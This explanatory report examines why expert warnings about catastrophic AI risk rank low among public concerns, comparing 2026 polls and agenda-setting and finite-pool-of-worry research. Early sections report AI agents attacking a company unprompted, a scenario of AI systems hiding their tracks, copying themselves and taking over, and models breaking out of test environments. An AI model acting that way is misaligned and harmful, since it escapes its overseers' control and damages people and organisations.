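# Why expert warnings about AI struggle for public attention

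## What the experts have warned of and what public attention means

Since 2023, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and the heads of several companies that build AI have publicly warned that advanced systems could do catastrophic harm, including causing human extinction. By autumn 2026, most Americans had heard some version of this warning, and most said it worried them when pollsters asked. But hardly any named AI as the country's main problem, and the cost of living mattered far more to voters in elections.

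Experts who warn about AI have claimed several different things. Anyone who has to get such a warning heard, or judge whether people have heard it, needs to know what the experts claim and which kind of attention is missing.

### The danger as the experts describe it

Most of the warnings are about losing control of AI systems. The reasoning starts from misalignment, which Nolan (2026) describes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* as the risk that a system's goals or behaviour differ from what its developers intended, perhaps in ways that stay hidden until the system has more autonomy or ability. If so, good behaviour in today's tests is weak evidence of how a system will behave later. A Google DeepMind employee, whom the blogger thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), said of AI in general,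 "We cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters."

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over much of the work of designing and training their successors, makes this worse. Each generation may build the next faster than people could, and the people responsible for catching a misaligned system would then have less and less time to do it. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told Nolan that it would be "insane" to hand over control in this way to a system that isn't clearly aligned.

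*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives one of the more concrete pictures of what could go wrong. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, starts from an incident in July 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, without being asked to. He worries that within six to twelve months, a swarm that is just as misaligned but more capable could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He does not present this as a firm forecast, and even at face value it describes an economic disaster far short of extinction.

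Catastrophic misuse is a separate danger, in which the AI system obeys a user who wants to do something terrible. Amodei names cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

The most extreme warnings concern existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. In comments that thezvi reprints, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group at the pessimistic end of the debate, describes one way extinction could happen. In his scenario, AI systems learn to hide their tracks and copy themselves, then raise their own intelligence and develop their own technology. They end up running automated factories that spread until humanity has no room left. Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is, and many people who have signed public warnings would not endorse his account.

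The experts have also tended to mention these dangers alongside much more familiar ones. The pause letter of March 2023 asked whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda and automate away all the jobs, just before asking about "loss of control of our civilization". Job loss, fraud and danger to children are present-day harms, meaning that people already experience them or expect to soon. So a listener who comes away thinking that "experts say AI is dangerous" may have her job or her son's phone in mind, and not extinction.

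### Five public warnings

- **March 2023, the pause letter.** In the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs would not do it quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme technological risks, named the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among them. Elon Musk signed too, according to the Los Angeles Times (2023).
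- **May 2023, the one-sentence statement.** Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei signed it, as did Bengio and another celebrated AI scientist, Geoffrey Hinton; the names are in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). They declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. They asked for no particular measure.
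- **October 2025, the superintelligence statement.** A much more mixed group, with Hinton and Bengio next to Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Hardin, in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the organisers' press release, defines that as AI able to outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories would lift the prohibition only once there was broad scientific consensus that the work could go ahead safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in.
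- **July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier".** More than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools, technical and political, for slowing AI development deliberately. Amodei signed, and so did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.
- **September 2026, "We Must Pace the Frontier".** Amodei called on his own industry to slow the rate at which it makes its models more capable. He proposed independent evaluators inside each company with the access of an employee, then common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as that is possible. Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators at once.

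The later warnings on the list come more from people inside the AI companies. In March 2023 the signatories were addressing the labs. Two months later three heads of labs signed the extinction statement, though nobody from Meta's leadership did. The July 2026 letter came entirely from people who work at AI companies, and 1,134 of them signed on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). It is unusual for employees of bitter rivals to sign a letter together, but those who did are a small share of the staff. One tally that thezvi reprints, with staff numbers from LinkedIn, puts the signatories at about 10% of Anthropic's workforce, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. Employees who didn't sign may still agree with the letter, so the percentages are weak evidence of how many disagree.

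Experts have asked for different things at different times. A person who loosely followed the news over these years heard them call for a six-month pause, then for treating AI risk as a "priority", without naming a specific measure, then for a prohibition, then for the option of slowing down later, and then for slowing down now. Amodei writes that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of stronger ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published at the end of November, he still rejects a pause, calling a stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but proposes legislation with speed limits on recursive self-improvement. Representative Greg Casar responded the same evening that AI too powerful for humans to control needs to be banned, and that he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to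 do so (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026).

Even people who signed the superintelligence statement have described it differently. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." He saw it as a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory wrote in Asia Times that it was an unequivocal call for a global ban.

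Some of this vagueness is deliberate. thezvi, who admires the July 2026 letter, argues that it attracted so many important names by leaving the full scope of the danger unstated and asking only for preparation. Soares objects that the public will take "address emerging risks" to mean AI models that sometimes break out of a test environment, while many signatories mean the possible end of human control over the future. Both are probably right about the wording, since a sentence that a thousand cautious employees will sign is unlikely to tell the public what those employees fear.

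These texts also gave ordinary people very little to do. The Future of Life Institute invited readers to sign the pause letter, and it made public support a condition in the superintelligence statement. The other requests were addressed to labs and governments. In the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers explain that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. They wanted to open up discussion and show publicly how many experts shared the concern, which were modest aims they could achieve without changing how anyone voted.

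### Four things "attention" can mean

Denise, an imagined voter in Ohio, hears on her car radio in September 2026 that the head of an AI company wants his own industry to slow down. She now has *awareness*, meaning that she has heard of the risk. A stricter test of awareness would be whether she mentions the risk when someone asks her what dangers AI poses without giving her a list.

In October a pollster calls and asks whether it worries her that AI could escape human control. She says yes, and she means it. This is *concern*, which means saying, when asked, that a risk is worrying. Her concern is real, but it was easy to express because the pollster raised the danger and she could agree that it was worrying without turning her attention from anything else.

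The pollster then asks what the most important problem facing the country is, and Denise says prices. The question measures *salience*, which is how high an issue ranks against others when people must choose. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, use the word in nearly the same way, for the public's ranking of an issue among the problems it thinks important. In November Denise votes for the candidate who talked about grocery bills. She doesn't know where either candidate stands on AI, and she has never written to her representative about it, given money to a campaign or gone to a protest. Any of those would have been *action*, and so would a vote cast because of AI.

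Denise is aware and concerned, but AI has low salience for her and she takes no action on it. A campaigner who reads only her answer about AI escaping human control will think the warning succeeded, while one who looks only at her ballot will think she never heard it and may spend the next year telling her about a risk she already knows about.

Salience differs from concern because it is relative. Denise may be just as frightened of AI as Amodei is and still put prices first, if her rent has gone up and she is short of money every month. A jump in petrol prices would be enough to move AI down her list, even if she worried about it no less. The rest of her list is mostly the everyday concerns that dominate surveys, above all prices, work, health care and housing.

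Worry doesn't necessarily lead to action, either. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times from October 2026, quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota whose position is close to Denise's. He said he can picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate around the clock, and he mentioned the film *The Terminator*. Then he said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it, you know." Ranking the issue higher might not change what he does, since he doesn't see anything to do. It also matters which danger a concerned person has in mind. Theusch worries first about his job, while a science teacher in the same story who wants more regulation talks mostly about children and privacy.

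Of the four, salience probably has the most to do with policy, if Trippenbach and colleagues read the political science correctly. They argue that when the public ranks an issue low, elites and institutions settle the outcome, whatever people tell pollsters they prefer. In the United States, they expect that to favour the technology industry. Most of them work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they have a stake in the claim. But their argument doesn't require mobilising everyone, and they are looking for particular groups of voters who might come to care enough to act. A few hundred thousand people whose top issue is AI could matter more to a legislator than a hundred million who agree that it is worrying.

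### High concern, low rank

By autumn 2026, then, awareness and concern were high but salience was low. The Associated Press found that large majorities of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and wanted the government to keep it under human control. Yet voters did not behave as though they had just heard that humanity might be at risk. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, written after the November midterms, Rob Wiblin judges that AI was not among the top three issues but was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest driver of the vote against the governing party. Wiblin hosts a podcast that takes AI risk very seriously, and this is his impression, not a measurement. If he is right, AI had some influence on the vote despite its low salience.

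The pattern is older than the 2026 campaign and isn't limited to Americans. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, where two of the four people who wrote *From Catastrophic to Concrete* work, surveyed the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents there also ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment, two years after the heads of three leading labs had signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

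That seems strange, because anyone who fully believed the warning would presumably rank it above food prices. Perhaps most people have heard it without really believing it, or believe it but see no use in dwelling on it. Or they may have understood it and reasonably decided that an overdue bill was more pressing. A poll that asks only whether people are worried can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

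## How to measure whether a warning has been noticed

In September 2026, one American pollster found that 73% of adults were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. When another asked people to name the country's most important problem, 1% named computers or technology. Both results are sound, because the first poll measured concern about one particular risk and the second measured which problem people ranked above all others.

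Pollsters mostly use four kinds of question. They ask how worried people are about AI, ask how important it is to their vote, have them choose a few issues from a list, or ask an open question that people answer in their own words. AI seems less important to people the more a question makes them weigh it against other issues.

### Asking how worried people are

On a concern scale, respondents say how much they worry about a danger the interviewer names. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of respondents were concerned, including 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from twelve days earlier, also found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, so Quinnipiac's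 result is probably not a fluke.

Judging by the Quinnipiac figure, experts don't have to start by persuading most people that AI could threaten human survival. But the figure doesn't measure how likely people think that is. Quinnipiac describes the worry as being that future AI systems "could potentially" threaten human survival, so someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can honestly say she is somewhat concerned.

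She also gives up nothing by saying so. The same is true of the 91% who told Quinnipiac that it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. Quinnipiac also found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development. That question did mention a drawback, but few people would feel slower AI development as a personal loss. Support would probably have been lower if the drawback had been a tax.

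The people who were concerned did not all have the same danger in mind. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Campaigners therefore overstate Quinnipiac's findings if they present the 73% as agreement with the experts' warning about loss of control.

The question may also have been leading. Quinnipiac's press release opens with a reference to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". That does no harm in a press release, but if interviewers read it out just before asking about human survival, it would increase the concern people reported. Anyone who wants to rely on the number should look for the questionnaire to check whether they did.

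The Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked about pace instead. In the AP-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times carried on 8 October, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. This question is better than one that only invites agreement, because people could answer either way. It still doesn't isolate the catastrophic warning, since people who fear only for their jobs would also say "too fast". Wording also affects the results. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The combined 77% is 13 points more than AP-NORC's "too fast" share.

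A concern scale is much more useful when pollsters use it to ask about several issues. For *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026), Pew Research Center surveyed 5,062 adults between 28 September and 4 October. Half were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, but more were very concerned about petrol and energy prices (74%), the price of food and consumer goods (73%), health care costs (69%) and housing (66%). Concern about AI was about level with concern that people who want work can't find it (48%), and far above concern about the stock market (21%).

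The same Pew series also indicates how quickly events can raise concern. In January, before the war with Iran, 43% were very concerned about petrol and energy prices. By October, that share had risen by 31 points.

### Rating how important an issue is

A second kind of question asks people to rate an issue's importance, usually to their vote. Pew Research Center (2026) reported on 8 October that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote in the midterms, against 84% for the economy. AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues, just behind abortion (46%) and gun policy (45%) and ahead of the environment and climate policy (41%).

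Pew didn't make voters rank the 16 issues, so a voter could call all of them very important. The 16 percentages add up to 823, so the average voter called about eight issues very important. The 44% figure for AI is therefore a much weaker claim than it first seems, because it counts voters who have AI somewhere among their eight or so priorities.

Other pollsters also get inflated ratings. Before the 2018 midterms, Gallup (2018) asked registered voters whether each of 12 issues would be extremely, very, moderately or not that important to their vote for Congress. Majorities rated 11 of them extremely or very important. The exception was the investigation into Russian involvement in the 2016 election, which 45% still rated that highly.

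Two AP-NORC results from around the same time show how much a question's format matters. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure AI stays under human control. But when AP-NORC asked registered voters what should be among the next Congress's highest priorities, only about four in ten chose new laws regulating AI, according to National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*. About eight in ten chose lowering the cost of living. The comparison isn't clean, since the groups differ and a person can want AI under control without wanting new laws. Still, asking about Congress's priorities makes respondents think about other issues too, and support for acting on AI looks half as large.

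Importance ratings are good for comparing issues within one list and for tracking one issue over time with the same wording. The 40-point gap between AI and the economy is therefore real, but the 44% is nearly impossible to interpret on its own.

### Making people choose

The obvious remedy is to limit how many issues people can pick. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In it, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Voters who thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two made up 25% of the sample.

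Those three numbers are enough to work out the rest. Per 100 voters:

| | AI in top two | AI not in top two | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction through AI is likely | 2 | 25 | 27 |
| Do not think so | 4 | 69 | 73 |
| All voters | 6 | 94 | 100 |

If 27 voters think AI is likely to cause human extinction and 25 of them leave AI out of their two main issues, only 2 of the 27, or about 7%, list it. The figure is 6% among all voters and about 5% among those who don't expect extinction. So knowing that a voter expects AI to wipe out humanity barely helps you predict whether she treats AI as one of her two main issues.

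The 2-point difference is uncertain, though, because both percentages are rounded. The 27% could be from 26.5% to 27.5%, and the 25% from 24.5% to 25.5%, so the unrounded difference is between 1 and 3 points. The share of believers who list AI could then be anywhere from 4%, which is lower than the share among other voters, to 11%, which is two or three times as high as theirs. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty, since 2% of this sample is only about 60 people.

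The poll is therefore poor evidence on whether believing that AI will probably end humanity makes a difference to how highly people prioritise AI, but much better evidence that any difference is small in absolute terms. Even with the most favourable rounding, roughly nine in ten of the people who hold that belief did not put AI in their top two.

It is still wrong to say they don't care, because that would include a voter whose third issue is AI. It is also doubtful that all of the 27% really expect extinction, because agreeing that it is likely was as easy as telling Quinnipiac that it was concerning. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives some reason for this doubt. The August 2025 poll asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. AI got 16%, behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%).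 YouGov didn't ask whether extinction was likely at all, and the poll is older, so its 16% can't simply replace The Argument's 27%. But AI looks less frightening when people have to compare it with other possible causes of extinction. In the same poll, 3% picked a zombie apocalypse, so small percentages may not reflect what people really believe.

Another weakness of forced-choice questions is that people can only choose what is on the list. In Rasmussen Reports' *Midterms 2026* (2026), 48% of likely voters said the economy would be the most important issue in deciding their vote, followed by immigration at 17% and health care at 11%. The issues Rasmussen reports go down to energy policy at 1% and don't include AI. A result like this is good evidence of how much the economy matters to voters, but it can't be evidence that they rank AI low.

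The length of the list also affects what a rank means. In a much-quoted finding from spring 2026 by Blue Rose Research, the pollster David Shor's firm, AI ranked 29th in importance out of 39 issues but had risen more than any other over the past year. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* describes the poll. AI had by then passed guns, climate change, child care, petrol prices and abortion, all well-known issues. Its rank was also only slightly lower, relative to the length of the list, than Pew's 11th of 16, at about three quarters of the way down compared with about two thirds.

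The fast rise also deserves some caution, because an issue near the bottom of a ranking can climb more easily and fall just as quickly. Petrol prices were below AI in Blue Rose's ranking, but worry about them grew a great deal between January and October. UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues* reports that Emerson's pollsters placed AI regulation directly after immigration and petrol prices in September. Emerson used a different list, so this result doesn't show that AI had climbed twenty places from 29th since the spring.

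Blue Rose's poll also contains a good example of a lopsided question. People had to choose between federal help for workers who lose their jobs to AI and incentives for American tech companies to keep innovating. Only the second option mentioned a drawback, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs in the US". Nearly 60% chose helping the workers. They might well have done so if the question had been balanced, but this result can't show that. The flaw doesn't make the 29th place wrong, but it does mean that one should check each result in a poll separately, even when they all come from the same firm on the same day.

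Some researchers avoid long lists by using MaxDiff, which shows people a few items at a time and repeatedly asks them to pick the strongest and the weakest. The researcher uses these choices to rank all the items. People can't call everything important, and they don't have to compare 39 issues at once. However, the ranking covers only the items the researcher included.

Some forced-choice polls ask respondents to predict voters' priorities, so their results shouldn't be quoted as public opinion. For the April edition of Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), pollsters asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Inflation and the cost of living got 93%, and AI and data centres got 6%. These staff advise legislators, so their beliefs about voters may affect policy more than what voters themselves believe.

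### Letting people answer in their own words

The hardest test of whether the public has noticed an issue is an open question. Gallup regularly asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" without offering a list of answers. In September 2026, 30% mentioned the government and poor leadership, the largest category, and 13% mentioned the high cost of living or inflation. Only 1% gave an answer that Gallup filed under "Advancement of computers/technology", its closest category to AI.

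For the July round, Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026) reports telephone interviews with a random sample of 1,200 adults and a margin of error of plus or minus 4 points. That margin applies to results near 50%. For a result near 1%, the margin is about one point, which is as large as the result itself. In a sample of that size, 1% is about a dozen people. From January to July 2026, the technology category reached 1% only in April, and in the other months too few people mentioned it to round up to 1%. It was at 1% again in August and September, but changes this small don't establish a trend.

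Crime, education, national security and the environment each got 1% in September, the same as AI. Health care got 3%, although half of registered voters told Gallup in October that it was extremely important to their vote, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*, which relays a report in The Hill. People care about many things that they don't name first. Gallup's open question is good for finding out whether an issue has become a top concern, but it hardly separates the many issues below, so the number of people who worry about AI could double without any visible change in the table.

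The percentages are also easy to misread because people can give more than one answer. September's add up to 133%, about four answers for every three people. The 13% for the cost of living therefore includes everyone who mentioned it, even if they named another issue first. The same is true of the 1% for technology, which makes that figure look even weaker.

Someone at Gallup then has to sort the answers into categories, and answers about AI could end up in several of them. Suppose Denise, the imagined Ohio voter, had told the interviewer that her nephew can't find work because companies now use AI. A coder might reasonably file that under unemployment and jobs. The 1% figure could therefore be too low, but the sizes of the other categories limit how far off it could be. Only 1% of answers in September fell under unemployment and jobs, so even if all of them had been about AI, the total would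 have been about 2%. If all of the "other non-economic" answers, another 5%, had also been about AI, which is absurd, the total would have been about 7%, roughly half the figure for the cost of living. The 1% could also be too high, because the technology category presumably includes people who were thinking of phones or social media.

Grouping survey answers can change which concern ranks first. Gallup's economic categories combined reached 31% in September, one percentage point above the single category for the government and poor leadership. A journalist could therefore report either the economy or the country's leaders as Americans' top worry, depending on whether the economic categories are combined. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) reported that Americans put politics first in Gallup's survey of 107 countries, which included about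 1,000 people in each.

### The 2026 results side by side

| Pollster and date (2026) | Sample | What people had to do | Result for AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 September | US adults | Say how concerned they are | 73% concerned about human survival (38% very) | 52% more worried about humans misusing AI than about AI agents |
| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times, 8 October | US adults | Judge the pace of AI | 64% too fast | 27% about right |
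| Pew Research Center, 28 September to 4 October | 5,062 US adults | Say how concerned they are | 50% very concerned about AI in the economy | 73% for food and consumer prices |
| Pew Research Center, 8 October | Registered voters | Rate importance to their vote | 44% very important | 84% for the economy |
| The Argument, in Jain, 29 May to 3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Pick two top issues | 6% | 27% think extinction through AI likely |
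| Gallup, September | US adults, by telephone | Name the most important problem | 1% for computers or technology | 13% for the cost of living |

The Argument's poll is the only one in this table that came before both the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July and Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, so its 6% may be out of date. Gallup's September figure is the best reason to think the share hasn't changed much, but for the reasons above, Gallup's poll would have detected only a very large shift.

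### Checking a claim about the public

Someone who reads that "the public is worried about AI", or that it "doesn't care", can check the claim in a few minutes.

1. Find the question and the answer options as people heard them. If a headline adds "very" and "somewhat" together, look at "very" alone. If one option carries a drawback and the other doesn't, set the result aside.
2. Decide what the question measures. A concern scale can support "the public is worried", but not "the public wants this dealt with first". A low rank can support "other things come first", but not "the public doesn't care".
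3. Check which danger people had in mind. Worry about jobs, misuse or the pace of development is not worry about extinction.
4. Look for another issue in the same poll. If there is none, the number can't tell you about salience, however high it is.
5. For a ranking, make sure that AI was on the list, then count the items and how many each person could pick.
6. For an open question, work out how high AI would come if the coders had misfiled every plausible answer. If it would still be far down, coding isn't the explanation.
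7. Believe a trend only if the same pollster used the same wording both times and the change is larger than the sampling error.

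## How everyday concerns compete with AI for attention

When experts warned about AI in 2026, Americans also had a war and a jump in petrol prices to think about. The obvious explanation for AI's low rank is that these troubles crowded it out. This could have happened because people can attend to only a few issues at once, or because they can only worry so much. Researchers have found fairly good evidence for a limit on attention and much weaker evidence for a limit on worry, so a voter who has stopped thinking about AI may still be as worried about it as before.

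### Prices, petrol and the war with Iran

The war with Iran began in February 2026, and by mid-October it had killed 21 American service members. Annual inflation rose from 2.4% in February to 3.7% in September, according to UA.News' *Poll*, which relays a report in The Hill. Outlook India put regular petrol at $4.284 a gallon in October, $1.265 more than a year earlier. If Denise, the imagined Ohio voter, fills a twelve-gallon tank every week, she pays about $15 more each time.

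AP's *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* reports on an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults conducted from 8 to 12 October. Among registered voters, 80% wanted lowering the cost of living to be one of the next Congress's highest priorities, and 68% wanted the same for ending the war. About four in ten wanted it for new laws on AI, roughly the same share as for investigating the Trump administration and more than for ending military aid to Israel.

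In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken in the last days before the 3 November election, 48% of registered voters called the cost of living the top issue for their vote. Another 26% chose democratic norms and 13% immigration, which left at most 13% for everything else. A year earlier, before the war, the cost of living was already first with 40%, according to Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025). The earlier result isn't limited to registered voters, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the war added to the lead the cost of living already had.

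People's everyday concerns also change when their household bills change. In December 2025, an AP-NORC poll asked people to name up to five issues for the government to work on. About four in ten named health care, up from a third the year before, after the government cut Medicaid spending and decided to end insurance subsidies. About a third mentioned the cost of living, compared with very few at the end of 2017, according to AP's *These are Americans’ biggest priorities for the government in 2026* (2025).

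Other countries show the same pattern. In Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), a median of 23% of adults across 107 countries named the economy as their country's main problem, followed by work at 10%, politics at 8% and safety at 7%. The economy was the most common answer in 71 of the countries, though not in the United States. Gallup also found that recent economic growth was a poor guide to how people saw the economy, and that their own finances mattered more. In countries at war, people mostly named physical safety instead.

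### The limited capacity of the public agenda

News coverage affects which issues people think are important, a process called agenda-setting. In *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, Zhu (1992) argued that this process is a zero-sum game, in which one issue can gain attention only if another loses it.

Everyday concerns compete with AI partly because space for news is limited. When Zhu wrote, an American network newscast ran for about 22 minutes and had room for 12 to 15 stories. More channels would add news, but audiences would have no more time in the day to follow it. Even when researchers let people name as many important issues as they liked, the average person named no more than four or five. Zhu also borrows the idea of "surplus compassion" from the sociologists Hilgartner and Bosk, meaning the concern people have left for other matters after dealing with the problems that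 affect them directly.

With two issues, his model of how an issue's share of the public changes from one week to the next comes down to this:

change in P = (b × M × Q) − (c × N × P)

P is the share of people who name the issue as the most important problem, and Q is the share who name a rival issue. M is the amount of news about the issue, and N is the amount about the rival. All four values are from the previous week. The constants b and c measure how strongly news influences people. The term with b represents people who switch from the rival to the issue, and the term with c represents people who switch away from the issue.

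Even in Zhu's model, a crowded agenda doesn't by itself explain why AI stays near the bottom. In Gallup's September poll, 1% named technology and 13% the cost of living. If both issues got equal coverage and that coverage was equally persuasive, AI would win 13 people for each one it lost, because many more people start out putting the cost of living first. AI's share would grow until the two were level. For AI to remain this far behind, it must get far less coverage, or its coverage must be much worse at changing people's priorities.

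Zhu tested the model on the three problems Americans named most between June 1990 and April 1991: the federal budget deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession. He counted stories on the front page of the New York Times and on three evening newscasts over 48 weeks, then compared the counts with 16 national polls, estimating the values between polls. News about the deficit drew public attention away from the war, mostly around the government shutdown of October 1990. News about the war drew attention away from the deficit, once after Iraq invaded Kuwait and again during the military build-up.

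The recession didn't fit the theory that issues compete for attention. Stories about the war or the deficit made more people name the recession, which Zhu attributes to reporters often speculating about the damage to the economy. He counts four of the six relationships he tested as competition, but two of those four weren't statistically significant. A stricter count would be two for the theory, two against and two unclear.

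The recession result is probably a good guide to 2026. Stories about the war with Iran were often also about petrol, so they may have kept people thinking about prices. Similarly, AI coverage that dwells on lost jobs could lead more people to name the economy without leading more to name AI.

Later research supports the general idea better than the 1992 test does. Peng and Zhu (2022), in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, analysed Gallup's polls from 1958 to 2020 and found that issues mainly competed with each other, and that this hadn't changed over time. Issues of material security, such as prices, were more likely to compete with each other than issues concerned more with values and quality of life. Jang and Park, in *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda*, studied online news, blogs and Twitter in the four months after the 2014 Sewol ferry disaster in South Korea. They too found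 that attention to some topics displaced attention to others, so the internet doesn't seem to have removed the limit on attention.

### What Gallup's monthly table adds

If economic troubles draw attention away from AI, more people should mention AI in months when fewer mention economic troubles. Gallup's monthly results allow a rough check.

| 2026 | Any economic problem | Government or poor leadership | War in the Middle East | Computers or technology |
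|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 32% | 28% | 5% | under 0.5% |
| April | 32% | 28% | 8% | 1% |
| May | 37% | 26% | 5% | under 0.5% |
| June | 36% | 26% | 4% | under 0.5% |
| July | 28% | 28% | 3% | under 0.5% |
| August | 38% | 25% | 5% | 1% |
| September | 31% | 30% | 7% | 1% |

In July the economic share fell by eight points, but the technology share didn't change. Immigration gained three points and government two. In August the economic share rose by ten points and the technology share rose slightly, although crowding out would have lowered it. So these two months show no sign that people turn to AI when they have less to say about the economy.

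The check can't rule out that everyday concerns crowd out AI, though. Concern about technology was already so low in Gallup's poll that it could hardly fall, and the poll is too coarse to pick up a small rise. The check also covers only seven months, and one better month may not make anyone feel that money is no longer a problem.

The table is stronger evidence that prices alone don't keep AI off people's lists. In September, 69% of respondents mentioned no economic problem, yet only 1% of the whole sample mentioned technology. Economic concern was not extreme in 2026 either. The share of respondents mentioning an economic problem reached 86% in February 2009, more than twice its highest value in these seven months. Much besides the cost of living was keeping AI off people's lists, above all anger at the government.

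### The finite pool of worry

The other account of competition is about emotion. The *finite pool of worry* is the hypothesis that more worry about one thing leaves less for others. The Association for Psychological Science credits the term to Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, who published on it in 1991. Weber (2006) applied it to climate change and warned that making the public more afraid of one risk may make it less concerned about others.

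Her main evidence is an experiment in which Argentine farmers rated from 0 to 10 how much they worried about politics, the climate, the cost of supplies and crop prices. They did this for two versions of the same planting decision, one of which included a forecast of bad weather. With the forecast, they worried more about the climate and less about politics, although nothing political had changed. In both versions, the farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate, with correlations of −0.50 and −0.47. These negative correlations are notable because people who give high ratings to everything would push them upwards. But rating several worries side by side may have encouraged the farmers to trade one off against another.

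Covid-19 provided a much larger test. If people's pool of worry is finite, the pandemic should have made them worry less about climate change. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Three of the four measures of climate change's perceived seriousness didn't change significantly. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale, a very small effect. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose Covid-19.

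The topics people discussed did change. The researchers also collected about 124 million tweets from Britain. The share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% before March 2020 to 0.064% between March and August.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same split in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to Covid-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but tended to worry more about it too. They conclude that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited. Weber is a co-author, so the doubts don't come only from the hypothesis's critics.

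There are good reasons not to apply this directly to AI. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of people's pool of worry after years of familiarity, and people have had much less time to become familiar with AI. They also mostly asked whether climate change was real and serious, which people can go on believing without feeling worried. A pandemic may also be a poor comparison for a year of rising prices. Earlier studies that Evensen and colleagues cite found that the 2008 recession did displace concern about climate change, and that people came to doubt that the problem was real or severe. Other evidence is also mixed. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of young people's stressors, cites research in which climate worry fell during armed conflicts.

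A hard year may draw people's attention away from AI without making them less worried about it. This is consistent with Pew's autumn survey, in which many Americans were still worried about AI, though even more were worried about petrol prices.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present-day harms

Critics of the experts' warnings make their own crowding-out argument, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. The editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes this statement.

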